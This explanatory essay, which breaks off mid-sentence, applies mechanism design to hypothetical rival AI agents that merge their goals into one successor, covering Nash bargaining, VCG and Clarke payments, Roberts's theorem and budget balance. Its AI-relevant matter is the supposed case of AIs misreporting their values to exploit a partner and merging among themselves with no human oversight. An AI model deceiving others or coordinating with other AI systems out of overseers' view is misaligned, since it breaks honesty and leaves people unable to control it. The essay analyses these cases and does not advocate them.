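# Side payments for honest reporting when rival AI agents merge their objectives

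## Merging two agents' objectives and the reward for misreporting them

A merger of objectives is a proposed way for advanced AI systems with different goals to avoid fighting one another. Each system hands its resources to a single successor, which pursues a combination of all their goals. The right combination depends on what each party values, and each party knows its own values better than anyone else does. A party may therefore get a successor it prefers by misreporting its values. Economists study this problem in mechanism design, the theory of rules for making joint decisions among people who hold private information and may lie about it. Their best-known remedy is a side payment, a transfer of resources separate from the decision itself, whose size depends on the reports so that honesty is each party's best option. Economists developed this remedy for auctions and public works, and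 rival AI systems are a less familiar and so far hypothetical case.

### The proposal

The writer Scott Alexander described such a merger, which he called a "values handshake", in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day post on Slate Star Codex that goes on to much wilder speculation. In his example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. The two could go to war when they meet, but war is a bad option. The loser may lose everything, and both sides spend resources on weapons that they could have spent on paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner may be so weakened that a third party destroys it. A losing superintelligence might also have a scorched-earth weapon that ruins the universe for everybody. If both can predict who would win, they don't need to fight.

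Alexander thinks the two AIs could do better than sign a treaty dividing the universe. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict and both AIs agree on this, each can rewrite itself into the same agreed successor, which fills the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Some resources may suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, and the successor can put each to its best use without trading across a border. A third party that threatens them would also face a single opponent.

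Alexander's story stipulates that both sides agree on the odds of victory, and it implicitly assumes that each side knows what the other wants. The second assumption is reasonable for an agent that only wants paperclips. But an agent that cares about many things, and is the only one that knows how it trades them off, can misreport those tradeoffs to its future partner.

### Why the successor maximises a weighted sum

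A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Rational parties should not settle for less, and this requirement alone nearly fixes the form of the successor's goal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the argument for two players who build a machine to act for both. The machine can randomise: from any two policies it can make a third, which follows the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. Now plot every policy as a point whose coordinates are the two players' expected utilities. Randomising fills in the straight line between any two points, so the points form a convex region, and at any point on the edge of a convex region one can lay a straight line that has the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights. Write $V_1(\pi)$ for the utility that the first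 player, going by its own beliefs, expects from a policy $\pi$, and $V_2(\pi)$ for what the second player expects by its own. The policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it maximises

$$\lambda V_1(\pi) + (1-\lambda) V_2(\pi),$$

so that the two weights are $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. It matters that each player's own beliefs go into its term, because the two may disagree about how the world works. If they hold the same beliefs, the economist John Harsanyi's theorem applies. In the wording of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, a later version of Critch's work, a Pareto optimal policy then maximises "a fixed, weighted linear combination of the principals' utilities".

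When two agents hold different beliefs, the weights that their merged objective gives to each of them have to change as evidence comes in. Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives everything to Alice when it sees red and everything to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 from an even split. Under any fixed weights at least one of them expects less than 27, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them likes cake. Critch finds that, in general, a Pareto optimal machine must judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predicted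 what the machine observed. This result relies on an assumption he calls critical, that the players already know each other's beliefs. Agents that were strangers would have to report their beliefs as well as their values, and could misreport either.

Weights are also easy to confuse with shares. Suppose one unit of matter can make either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and the successor weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4. It will make only paperclips, because each unit counts for more that way. The thumbtack AI, which could expect 40% of everything from a war, would do better to fight. A 60–40 division of output needs equal weights and a separate rule for breaking the tie. Critch notes that where the edge of the region is flat, weights select a whole stretch of it rather than a single point. He also notes that "maximize player 1's utility function" is a Pareto optimal policy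 too. Two utility functions also have no common scale, so an agent that doubles all its reported utilities in effect doubles its weight. The parties therefore need a further rule to select a deal, and applying it will require information about what each of them values and what each would get without a deal.

### How a liar picks the outcome

Such a rule, called a bargaining solution, takes each party's utility for every possible outcome, together with the disagreement point (what each gets if the talks fail), and returns one outcome. The best known is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. A party gains nothing by doubling all its reported utilities, because that doubles every product. Subtler lies still work, and Stuart Armstrong showed how well in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. His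 *Lying in negotiations* gives the general argument.

1. X and Y agree on a bargaining solution that looks only at the reported utilities and the disagreement point. X reports honestly. Y knows X's utilities and is free to lie about its own.
2. Label an outcome O "admissible" if there is some possible partner, with some utility function $u_O$, who would have ended up at O when bargaining with X under this rule.
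3. Y reports $u_O$ as its own utility function. The rule has no way to distinguish Y from that partner, and returns O.
4. Y can therefore choose whichever admissible outcome it likes best.

Under the Nash solution, every outcome that both parties prefer to disagreement is admissible. One example has three outcomes and a disagreement point worth 0 to each party.

| Outcome | X's utility | Y's true utility | Y's false report |
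|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | −100 |
| B | 6 | 6 | −100 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 |

With honest reports, the products for A, B and C are 20, 36 and 9, so the rule selects B. With the false report, only C appears better than disagreement for both sides, so the rule selects C. Y then gets 9 instead of the 6 it would have got by reporting honestly, and X gets 1. The lie has to be large because the Nash solution can also select lotteries. If Y had claimed −10 for A and B, the rule would have chosen a lottery between A and C. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, makes the same point about lotteries and shows that letting an outsider set the disagreement point does not help. He concludes that a bargainer who faces an informed liar gains next to nothing over the disagreement point "while thinking you got a good deal". If both sides lie in this way, the usual result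 is the disagreement point, which for the paperclip and thumbtack AIs is the war.

This argument alone does not prove that an agent gains by lying, because the liar's favourite among the admissible outcomes could be the one that honesty would have produced. Armstrong gives the example of the random dictator, a rule under which a lottery with agreed odds gives one party the whole decision. Y's report matters only if Y wins, and in that case Y wants its true favourite, so nobody gains by lying. But the rule also loses almost all the benefit of merging. A 60–40 lottery between the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI reproduces the odds of the war without its damage, but the winner still gets even the resources that suit the loser's purposes.

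Armstrong's earlier post, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, shows that no rule that treats the two parties alike can be Pareto optimal and also make honesty each party's best choice. Write each outcome as a pair, with X's utility first. In one bargaining problem the outcomes are (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), and by symmetry the rule must pick (0.95, 0.95). In another they are (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (1, 0), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and the rule must pick (0.55, 0.55). Suppose Y lies in the first problem and claims that (0.95, 0.95) is worth only 0.4 to it. Suppose X lies in the second and claims 0.6 for (0.4, 0.6) and 0.95 for (0.6, 0.4). The two sets of reports are now identical, so the rule must treat them the same, and one of the two lies will succeed whichever deal it picks. On those reports the Pareto optimal deals run from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and on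 to (1, 0), with lotteries in between. If the rule picks a deal before the corner at (0.95, 0.4), Y's true payoff in the first problem is a weighted average of 1 and 0.95, which is more than the 0.95 it would get by being honest. If the rule picks the corner or anything past it, X's true payoff in the second problem is at least 0.6, which is more than the 0.55 it would get by being honest.

Armstrong offers four remedies in *Lying in negotiations*:

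- Use only rules that are hard to exploit, which he calls "the counsel of despair" because it gives up most of the gains from trade.
- Find out what the other party really values, by inspecting its code, its history and its reactions.
- Hide one's own utility function, so that the liar does not know which lie to tell.
- Deal with many parties at once, since a single false report that exploits all of them is harder to construct.

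He adds that people who bargain repeatedly can punish a known liar. That check is weak in a merger, because the original parties no longer exist afterward to punish anyone. The second remedy, inspection, would make payments unnecessary if it worked perfectly, and AI systems may be easier to inspect than people. Payments are for cases where inspection leaves some doubt.

Side payments are economists' standard remedy for misreporting. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains why they are useful by starting from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that select one of three or more outcomes from the parties' rankings of them. If every outcome can occur and no one can ever gain by misreporting, one party is a dictator. Nisan presents money as a way around this result because it measures how much a party prefers one outcome to another and because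 parties can transfer it to each other.

### Types, mechanisms and honest reports

To illustrate the definitions, suppose two agents have settled everything about their merger except the use of one contested galaxy, which can serve the goals of only one of them. Each agent's value for the galaxy is a number between 0 and 1, in units of other resources. An agent with value 0.7, for example, would give up as much as 0.7 units of undisputed matter elsewhere to have it. The two values are drawn independently and uniformly from this range. Each agent knows this and its own value, but not the other's value.

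An agent's type is what it privately knows. In a full merger, the type is how much the agent values each possible outcome; in the contested-galaxy example, it is a single number. A report is the type the agent claims to have. A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the agents' reports into a decision and a set of payments. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, which Hurwicz shared. In his broader version, participants send messages of any kind, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages.

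Most of the theory assumes transferable utility, which economists also call quasi-linear. If the mechanism takes decision $d$ and gives agent $i$ a payment $t_i$ (negative if the agent pays), the agent's payoff is

$$u_i = v_i(d) + t_i,$$

where $v_i(d)$ is its value for the decision. The contested-galaxy example simply assumes that some resource works this way for both agents, and whether rival AIs would have one is a serious question in itself. Where the assumption holds, it simplifies the merger a good deal. The efficient decision is the one with the largest sum of the agents' true values, measured in the payment resource. Any other decision leaves room for a switch plus a payment that would benefit both. So the parties no longer have to bargain over weights in order to decide what happens to the galaxy. The decision maximises the plain sum, and they can divide the gains through payments.

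A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report. It is Bayesian truthful if honest reporting is best on average for each agent, given its beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are honest. The Bayesian condition is easier to meet but relies on more assumptions, and it can fail when the agents' beliefs are wrong.

Two further requirements are budget balance and the participation constraint. Budget balance means that the payments sum to zero, so the mechanism needs no outside resources and destroys none. The participation constraint requires that each agent expect at least as much from the mechanism as from its fallback, which is what it gets if there is no merger, for example its expected result from conflict.

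The revelation principle largely justifies modeling a negotiation between two superintelligences, with its offers, threats and gradual disclosures, as a single round of reports. Whatever any mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a mechanism that asks each agent for its type and makes honesty the best answer can achieve too. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, extended it to the Bayesian case later in the decade.

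To prove this, let $m(t)$ be the message that an agent of type $t$ sends in some equilibrium of a given mechanism. A new mechanism can ask each agent for its type, work out the message that type would have sent in the old mechanism, and return what the old mechanism would have returned. If an agent of type $t$ could gain by reporting another type $t'$, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending $m(t')$ instead of $m(t)$. That is impossible, because $m(t)$ was its best message in equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and it gives the same outcomes.

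The revelation principle is useful in practice for proving impossibility. If no truthful one-round mechanism can achieve an outcome, then no other protocol can, no matter how long or complex. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a mechanism may have several equilibria, some of them bad, so the existence of an honest one does not guarantee that the agents will play it.

Armstrong's bargaining solutions assume that reports are honest. A designer can instead consider only mechanisms in which each party does best by reporting honestly. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalised the Nash solution to two parties with private information in this way. The restriction can still leave the parties worse off than if their reports could be trusted, and the galaxy example shows how large that loss can be.

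### What the contested galaxy is worth

If a coin decides who gets the galaxy, the winner's value is on average 1/2, and so is the expected total value. If the agent with the higher value always gets it, the expected total is the average of the larger of the two numbers. Both numbers are below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger one has density $2x$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \frac{2}{3}.$$

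Knowing who values the galaxy more is thus worth 1/6 on average, a third more than the coin achieves.

The obvious way to reach the higher total is to ask both agents for their values and give the galaxy to the one with the higher report. Nisan considers this rule for an auction in which the winner pays nothing, and observes that every bidder gains by exaggerating. A higher report can only raise an agent's chance of winning, and the agent pays nothing for it. Both agents therefore claim 1, a coin breaks the tie, and the expected total is back at 1/2. Armstrong's remedy of hiding one's own values doesn't help here, because neither agent needs to know anything about the other to tell this lie.

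No rule without payments can achieve an expected total above 1/2. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider rules under which honest reporting is best. Without payments, an agent with value $v$ that reports $r$ expects $v$ times its probability of winning with report $r$, so every agent with a positive value wants the report with the highest probability of winning. Honesty can be best for all of them only if every report gives the same probability, say $c_1$ for the first agent and $c_2$ for the second. Each agent's chance of winning then does not depend on its value, so the expected total is $(c_1 + c_2)/2$, which cannot exceed 1/2 because $c_1 + c_2$ cannot exceed 1. The same argument holds if the galaxy is split into shares, provided an agent's value for a share is proportional to the share's size.

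Payments break this deadlock because they can make a high report expensive enough that only an agent with a high value wants to give one. There is reason to expect that the agents will have to give something up. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that, in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave no participant worse off for joining and always reach a Pareto optimal result. In the one-galaxy example, the two agents have 1/6 of a unit to gain on average. The questions are whether payments can recover this gain, and how much of it, or of something else they care about, the agents would have to give up.

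## Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

Side payments can ensure that the galaxy always goes to the agent that values it more, which is worth the full 1/6 before accounting for what happens to the payments. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism does this by making the efficient decision and charging each agent for the harm its participation does to the others. It is named after three people who published versions of it between 1961 and 1973. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the principle as "charge each individual the cost to all others of his choice".

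### The loser's report as the price

Both agents report how much they value the contested galaxy. The agent with the higher report gets it and pays the amount the other agent reported. The loser pays nothing.

Suppose A values the galaxy at 0.9 and B at 0.6, and both are honest. A wins, pays 0.6 and comes out 0.3 ahead. The payment equals the value B loses because of A's presence, since B would otherwise have had the galaxy. A's report decides whether A wins, but it has no effect on the price. Any report above 0.6 wins A the galaxy for 0.6, and any report below 0.6 loses A the 0.3 gain. B could win only by claiming more than 0.9, and would then pay 0.9 for something worth 0.6 to it. An agent that exaggerates therefore risks buying at a price above its own value, a risk it did not face when the galaxy was free.

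Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the winner of a sealed-bid auction pay the second-highest bid. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidders bid less than the object is worth to them and try to guess how far the others will do the same. Vickrey thought the change might improve the allocation of resources while hurting sellers less than one would at first expect.

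### The general rule and the proof

With more agents and more outcomes, write $\hat v_i(d)$ for the value that agent $i$ reports for a decision $d$, as distinct from its true value $v_i(d)$. The mechanism picks $d^*$, the decision with the largest sum of reported values, and gives agent $i$ the Groves payment

$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(d^*) - h_i,$$

where $h_i$ can be any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. Agent $i$ has no way to change it.

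Honesty is then a dominant strategy. Agent $i$'s payoff is

$$v_i(d^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(d^*) - h_i,$$

and its report affects this only through the choice of $d^*$. So agent $i$ wants the decision that maximises its true value plus everyone else's reported values. The mechanism maximises agent $i$'s reported value plus everyone else's reported values. If agent $i$ reports honestly, these are the same sum, and the mechanism picks the best decision for agent $i$ on its behalf. A lie can at most lead to an equally good one.

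The argument holds regardless of whether the others are honest, what agent $i$ believes about them, or how their values are distributed. Even an agent that knows its partner's values exactly, like the informed liar in Armstrong's bargaining problem, gains nothing from that knowledge.

The term $h_i$ does not affect honesty, but it determines who pays whom. If it is zero, the winner of the galaxy pays nothing and the loser receives 0.9 from somewhere, so that each agent ends up with 0.9. Somebody outside the merger would have to supply that. Clarke's choice avoids this. It sets

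$$h_i = \max_d \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j(d),$$

the most that the others could have had if agent $i$ had not taken part. Agent $i$ then pays the difference between that amount and what the others get from $d^*$. Economists call this the Clarke tax. It is never negative, so the mechanism needs no outside resources, though it does collect a sum that has to go somewhere.

People who share the cost of a park in proportion to how much they say they want it have a reason to understate their demand. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) proposes a scheme in which each person pays a fixed charge and a variable one. The fixed charge depends on how much of the good the group would have supplied if that person had stated no demand, so the person cannot influence it. The variable charge covers the difference between that quantity and the actual one, pricing each extra unit at its cost less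 what the others are willing to pay for it.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973) considers a large company whose head allocates resources using messages from division managers. The managers know more than the head does, and a manager who sends false information may get a better allocation. Groves's solution adds to each division's own profit the profit that the head expects all the other divisions to make, given the messages, minus a constant. He compares this with ordinary profit-sharing, in which every manager gets a fixed share of the total. Profit-sharing also makes honesty best, and the head needs less information, but it works only if the head receives the profits and can base pay on them. When rival AIs merge, nobody can directly measure how much the successor's work is worth to each founder, so the payments have to rest on the reports.

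### A merger with a compromise

A merger is appealing because it may allow a compromise, which is impossible when the agents compete for a galaxy that only one of them can use. Suppose that A and B can build a successor that pursues A's goal, B's goal, or a compromise. The table gives each agent's true value for each outcome and the payment it would owe under Clarke's version of the rule, both in units of the payment resource.

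| Outcome | A's value | B's value | Total | Price to A | Price to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's goal | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 6 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| B's goal | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The compromise wins with a total value of 13, of which A gets 7 and B gets 6. Without A, B would have had its own goal, worth 9 to it, so A pays the difference of 3. Without B, A would have had 10, so B also pays 3. After the payments, A is left with 4 and B with 3, which are the amounts each agent's presence adds to the total (13 − 9 for A and 13 − 10 for B).

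Suppose A exaggerates and claims its own goal is worth 20. A's goal wins with 20 against 13, and A pays 9, the value B loses. A is left with 10 − 9 = 1 instead of 4. If B instead claims 20 for its own goal, B gets it, pays 10 for something worth 9, and ends up with −1 instead of 3.

No other lie helps A either, because the prices in A's column depend only on B's report, and A's report only picks a row. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of Western and Russian work, gives the general version, which economists call the taxation principle. A rule is dominant-strategy truthful exactly when it in effect offers each agent a menu that does not depend on that agent's report, then gives the agent the option that is best for it according to the report.

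The same payments make the lie that worked under the Nash bargaining solution unprofitable. If the utilities in that example (10, 6 and 1 for X, and 2, 6 and 9 for Y) are amounts of a payment resource, a Y that lies to get its favourite outcome pays 10 − 1 = 9 and is left with nothing. An honest Y gets 2, because the first two outcomes tie at a total of 12 and both leave Y with 2 after payment. The assumption about utilities is necessary because the VCG mechanism works only if both agents report in the same unit and have to pay in it.

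Ephrati and Rosenschein, computer scientists at the Hebrew University, proposed the Clarke tax for automated agents in 1991 as a substitute for negotiation. Their agents vote on which state to bring a shared world into. In one example, set in a toy world of blocks, three agents have goals worth 2, 3 and 4 to them. If each agent values only states that fully satisfy its goal, the agent whose goal is worth 4 wins and pays 3, as in a Vickrey auction. Each agent can instead value a state at its goal's worth minus the cost of getting from that state to the goal. A state one move away from all three goals then wins with a total of 6, against 5 for its closest rivals. Nobody pays, because this state would have at least tied for first if any one agent had been left out.

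### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that an agent's value for a decision depends only on what that agent knows. If B has information that bears on A's value, the rule can fail to make honesty B's best choice. Suppose that B has surveyed the galaxy and A has not. The galaxy is worth 0.8 to A if it is rich in metals and 0.2 if it is poor, and it is worth 0.5 to B either way. It is rich. If B reveals this, the mechanism counts A's value as 0.8, A wins, and B gets nothing. If B claims that the galaxy is poor, the mechanism counts A's value as 0.2, and B wins, pays 0.2 and comes out 0.3 ahead. This problem matters in practice because AIs from different parts of the universe would probably know different things about it. The same problem arises in Critch's setting when the parties have to report beliefs as well as values.

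The proof also covers only the case where a single agent changes its report, not cases where agents coordinate their lies or one agent splits into copies and reports several times.

Honest reporting need not be the only equilibrium, either. In the galaxy example, suppose B always claims 1 and A always claims 0, whatever their true values. B gets the galaxy for nothing, and A cannot gain by outbidding B, because it would have to pay at least 1. This is an equilibrium, though the galaxy often goes to the agent that values it less. It is fragile, since A would lose nothing by reporting honestly, and B could then pay more than the galaxy is worth to it. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979) shows that every equilibrium that holds for all types leads to the same decision as honesty if the possible decisions form a continuum and the total value of a decision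 is a smooth, strictly concave function with a peak inside the range. A successor that can divide its effort between two goals in any proportion, with diminishing returns to each, might meet this condition, but the allocation of an indivisible galaxy does not.

The proof takes the list of outcomes as given, but a merger has no obvious neutral list of possible successor goals. Ephrati and Rosenschein had their agents declare their goals, built the candidate states from the declarations, and only then held the vote with the tax. They also considered skipping the vote and computing the best state directly from the declared goals. In their example, the first agent could then add false items to its goal and bring about a state worth 2 to it instead of 1. The shortcut gives agents a reason to lie again because it lets the declarations determine the result without a tax on them.

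### Why no other efficient rule works

The uniqueness results exclude any other rule that is just as efficient and truthful but has more convenient payments, if the agents' possible types are varied enough.

The galaxy example shows why. Suppose B reports 0.6. A's payment can depend on A's own report only through whether A wins, because otherwise A would choose the cheapest report that gives the same outcome. Let $p$ be the charge for winning minus the charge for losing. An efficient rule must let A win when its value is 0.61 and lose when its value is 0.59. If $p$ were above 0.61, an A with value 0.61 would gain by reporting a losing value, and if $p$ were below 0.59, an A with value 0.59 would gain by reporting a winning one. The same argument applies to values arbitrarily close to 0.6, so $p$ must equal 0.6. The charge for losing can be any function of B's report. This function is the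 $h_i$ in the Groves payment, and it is the only part of the payment that can be chosen freely.

The step that determines $p$ requires that A could have values just above and just below 0.6. If A's value could only be 0.2 or 0.9, any $p$ between those two numbers would work. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved the general result in 1977: if agents may have any values at all, every rule that is both efficient and dominant-strategy truthful uses Groves payments. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the result also holds for much smaller sets of types if one can pass smoothly from any type to any other, as in a convex set such as the interval from 0 to 1.

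As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet point out, dominance is equivalent to requiring only that honesty be each agent's best reply when the others are honest, for every combination of types they might have. Any report the others could make, true or false, is the honest report of some type they might have been, so a best reply to every honest report is a best reply to every report. A weaker requirement has to rely on the agents' beliefs about how likely the various types are.

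By the revelation principle, the result also holds for negotiations of any length. Two AIs that require an efficient merger, and honesty that does not depend on what either believes about the other, will end up with Groves payments however they negotiate, and can choose only $h_i$.

### Weighted rules and Roberts's theorem

The agents might accept an inefficient rule if it were truthful and suited them better in other ways. Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 how little this adds. His theorem concerns rules that pick one decision for each set of reports, without lotteries, and combine it with payments. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, set out the conditions. There are finitely many possible decisions and at least three of them, every decision is the result of some set of reports, and each agent's value for each decision can be any real number, independently of the rest.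 Then every dominant-strategy truthful rule picks the decision that maximises

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \hat v_i(d) - \kappa(d)$$

for some weights $\lambda_i$, none negative and not all zero, and some fixed handicap $\kappa(d)$ for each decision. Economists call such a rule an affine maximiser. The efficient rule is the case with equal weights and no handicaps.

Without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorship. Payments allow any weighting of the agents, from all the weight on one agent to equal weights. Roberts's formula is nearly the same as Critch's $\lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda)V_2$, but Critch required a deal that wastes nothing, while Roberts required only that nobody gain by lying. Mishra and Sen show that the handicaps drop out if the rule must also treat all decisions alike. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's result to some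 agents whose utility is not linear in the payment resource. In this extension, willingness to pay replaces value, and the rule must also leave nobody worse off for joining and never pay an agent to take part.

Without the condition that values can be any number, a rule can be truthful even though no fixed weights reproduce it. Mishra and Sen give an example with two agents, three decisions a, b and c, and values between 0 and 1. The rule picks c whenever the first agent prefers c to b by at least 0.5. Otherwise it picks the decision with the largest total value, after deducting 1.5 from a's total. Suppose the first agent values b at 0.1 and c at 0.7, while the second values them at 0.9 and 0.1. The totals are 1.0 for b and 0.8 for c, but the rule still picks c. The rule is truthful because it in effect caps at 0.5 the price the first agent pays for getting c instead of b.

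Roberts's theorem does not cover the contested galaxy either, because there are only two possible decisions and each agent values losing at zero. One truthful rule gives the galaxy to A at a price of $b^2$ when $a > b^2$, and otherwise to B at a price of $\sqrt{a}$. This is not a weighted rule, and any other increasing function could replace the square. So the theorem constrains a full merger, which has many possible successors and values of any size, more tightly than it constrains a dispute over one object.

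Weighted rules are also truthful. Agent $i$ pays the others' weighted loss (handicaps included) divided by its own weight $\lambda_i$. Its payoff multiplied by $\lambda_i$ is then the weighted total that the mechanism maximises, minus a term the agent cannot affect, so the earlier proof still applies. An agent with zero weight has no influence and pays nothing.

Suppose the two agents agree on a weight of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B before either of them reports. A wins the galaxy if $0.6a > 0.4b$, or if its value is more than two thirds of B's, and it then pays $\tfrac{2}{3}b$. If B wins, it pays $1.5a$. With values of 0.9 and 0.6, A wins as before but pays 0.4 instead of 0.6. With values of 0.5 and 0.6, A still wins, even though it values the galaxy less than B does.

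Over all the values they might have, A wins two times out of three, so a weight of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance. To give A exactly that chance, the weights would have to be 5/9 and 4/9. The cost of the 0.6 and 0.4 weights in lost value is small. It arises only when $a$ lies between $\tfrac{2}{3}b$ and $b$, and it averages

$$\int_0^1 \int_{2b/3}^{b} (b-a)\, da\, db = \int_0^1 \frac{b^2}{18}\, db = \frac{1}{54},$$

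a ninth of the 1/6 that the efficient rule gains over a coin toss.

In the three-way merger, the same weights give A's goal a weighted value of 6, the compromise 6.6 and B's goal 3.6. The compromise still wins, but A now pays (3.6 − 2.4)/0.6 = 2 and B pays (6 − 4.2)/0.4 = 4.5, leaving A with a net value of 5 and B with 1.5. Once A's weight passes two thirds, A's goal beats the compromise, even though the compromise's total unweighted value is 3 higher.

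The weights must not depend on what the agents say about themselves. A's price for the galaxy is B's report times the ratio of B's weight to A's. If A could raise its own weight by claiming a larger fleet, it would lower its price and so have an incentive to exaggerate. Even if both sides can verify each other's strength, whether strength should count in the weights is a separate question.

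## Where the payments go: budget balance

When A wins the contested galaxy and pays 0.6, neither agent may receive those 0.6 units. In an auction, the seller takes the payment. Two merging AIs have no seller, so the simplest way for them to follow Clarke's rule is to destroy the resources, which economists call money burning. The loss can exceed the agents' total gain from making the right decision.

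### What two agents lose

The tax on the galaxy equals the smaller of the two values. The two values add up to 1 on average and the larger one averages 2/3, so the tax averages 1/3 and leaves the pair with 1/3. A coin toss would have left them with 1/2 on average. Clarke's rule gains the pair 1/6 by giving the galaxy to the agent that values it more, but the tax takes away twice that much.

The merger with a compromise has the same problem. The taxes leave A with 4 and B with 3. If they skipped the reports and tossed a coin between their goals, A could expect 5 and B 4.5. The compromise is worth 13 in total, 3.5 more than the coin toss, but the agents pay 6 in taxes to learn this. If the compromise were worth $W$ in total, the taxes would come to $19 - W$ and the agents would keep $2W - 19$ between them, which exceeds the coin toss's 9.5 only when $W$ is above 14.25.

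### Why the agents cannot take the tax back

Suppose the agents collect the tax and each takes back half. With honest reports of 0.9 and 0.6, B loses the galaxy and receives 0.3. But B's report sets the tax, so B can increase its share to 0.445 by reporting 0.89. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2016) cites a newspaper's advice to quarrelling heirs that amounts to the same scheme, in which the family auctions the estate's contents among themselves and divides the proceeds equally. An heir who expects to be outbid on an item therefore has a reason to push up its price.

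Ephrati and Rosenschein give an example in which the lie also changes the decision. In their toy world of blocks, three honest agents settle on a state worth 1 to the first agent, and nobody owes tax. Now suppose the first agent knows that the three will share any tax equally, so it understates its value for that state and overstates its value for another. A third state then wins, which is worth nothing to the first agent, but the other two agents owe 2 each. The first agent's share of the 4 is 4/3, more than the 1 it would have had by being honest.

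A refund is harmless only if the agent receiving it cannot influence it, so in the general rule it must be part of $h_i$, the term that depends only on the others' reports. To see whether such refunds could add up to the whole tax, suppose each agent values the galaxy at either 0.4 or 0.8. Let $r_A(b)$ be A's refund when B reports $b$, and $r_B(a)$ be B's refund when A reports $a$.

| A's value | B's value | Tax | Refunds that must equal it |
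|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $r_A(0.4) + r_B(0.4)$ |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $r_A(0.8) + r_B(0.8)$ |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | $r_A(0.8) + r_B(0.4)$ |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $r_A(0.4) + r_B(0.8)$ |

The table uses each of the four refunds once when the agents' values are equal and once when they differ. The refunds must add up to 1.2 in the equal cases and 0.8 in the others, so no set of refunds can meet both requirements.

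When agents may hold any values over the possible decisions, no rule can be efficient, make honesty a dominant strategy and balance the budget. Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, credit this general theorem to Green and Laffont (1979). In this setting, every efficient rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy uses Groves payments, so none of them balances the budget.

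Before subtracting $h_A$ and $h_B$, a Groves rule for two agents pays them a combined amount equal to the total value of the decision. The budget balances only if that total is always the sum of one part that depends only on A's type and another that depends only on B's type. Two agents whose goals never compete would meet this condition, but they would have little to negotiate about.

There is an exception for larger groups. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet report that Groves and Martin Loeb found in 1975 that the budget can balance when the value functions have a particular quadratic form. Suppose a successor has to choose a number $x$, and an agent whose ideal is $\theta_i$ loses $(x-\theta_i)^2$. The efficient choice is the average of the ideals. With three agents, pay agent 1

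$$t_1 = -(x-\theta_2)^2 - (x-\theta_3)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(\theta_2-\theta_3)^2,$$

and pay the others by the same formula with the labels exchanged. The last term does not depend on agent 1's report, so this is a Groves payment, and the three payments always sum to zero. If the ideals are 0, 0 and 3, the successor chooses 1, and the agent with ideal 3 pays 1 to each of the others. This works because the total loss depends only on the squared gaps between pairs of ideals, and the gap between any two agents can go into the payment of the third. Two agents have no third, so the exception is no use to them.

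### Refunds that return most of the tax

A group cannot balance its budget fully in general, but it can often recover most of the tax. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) proposes a simple refund for problems like the contested galaxy, where each outcome benefits a single agent. Each of the $n$ agents receives $1/n$ of the second-highest report among the other agents.

In his example four agents value the prize at 10, 8, 5 and 4, and the winner pays 8. For each of the top two agents, the second-highest report among the others is 5, so each receives 5/4. For each of the bottom two it is 8, so each receives 2. The refunds come to 6.5 of the 8 units. In general, with the values ranked $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge v_3$ and so on, the amount that nobody gets back is

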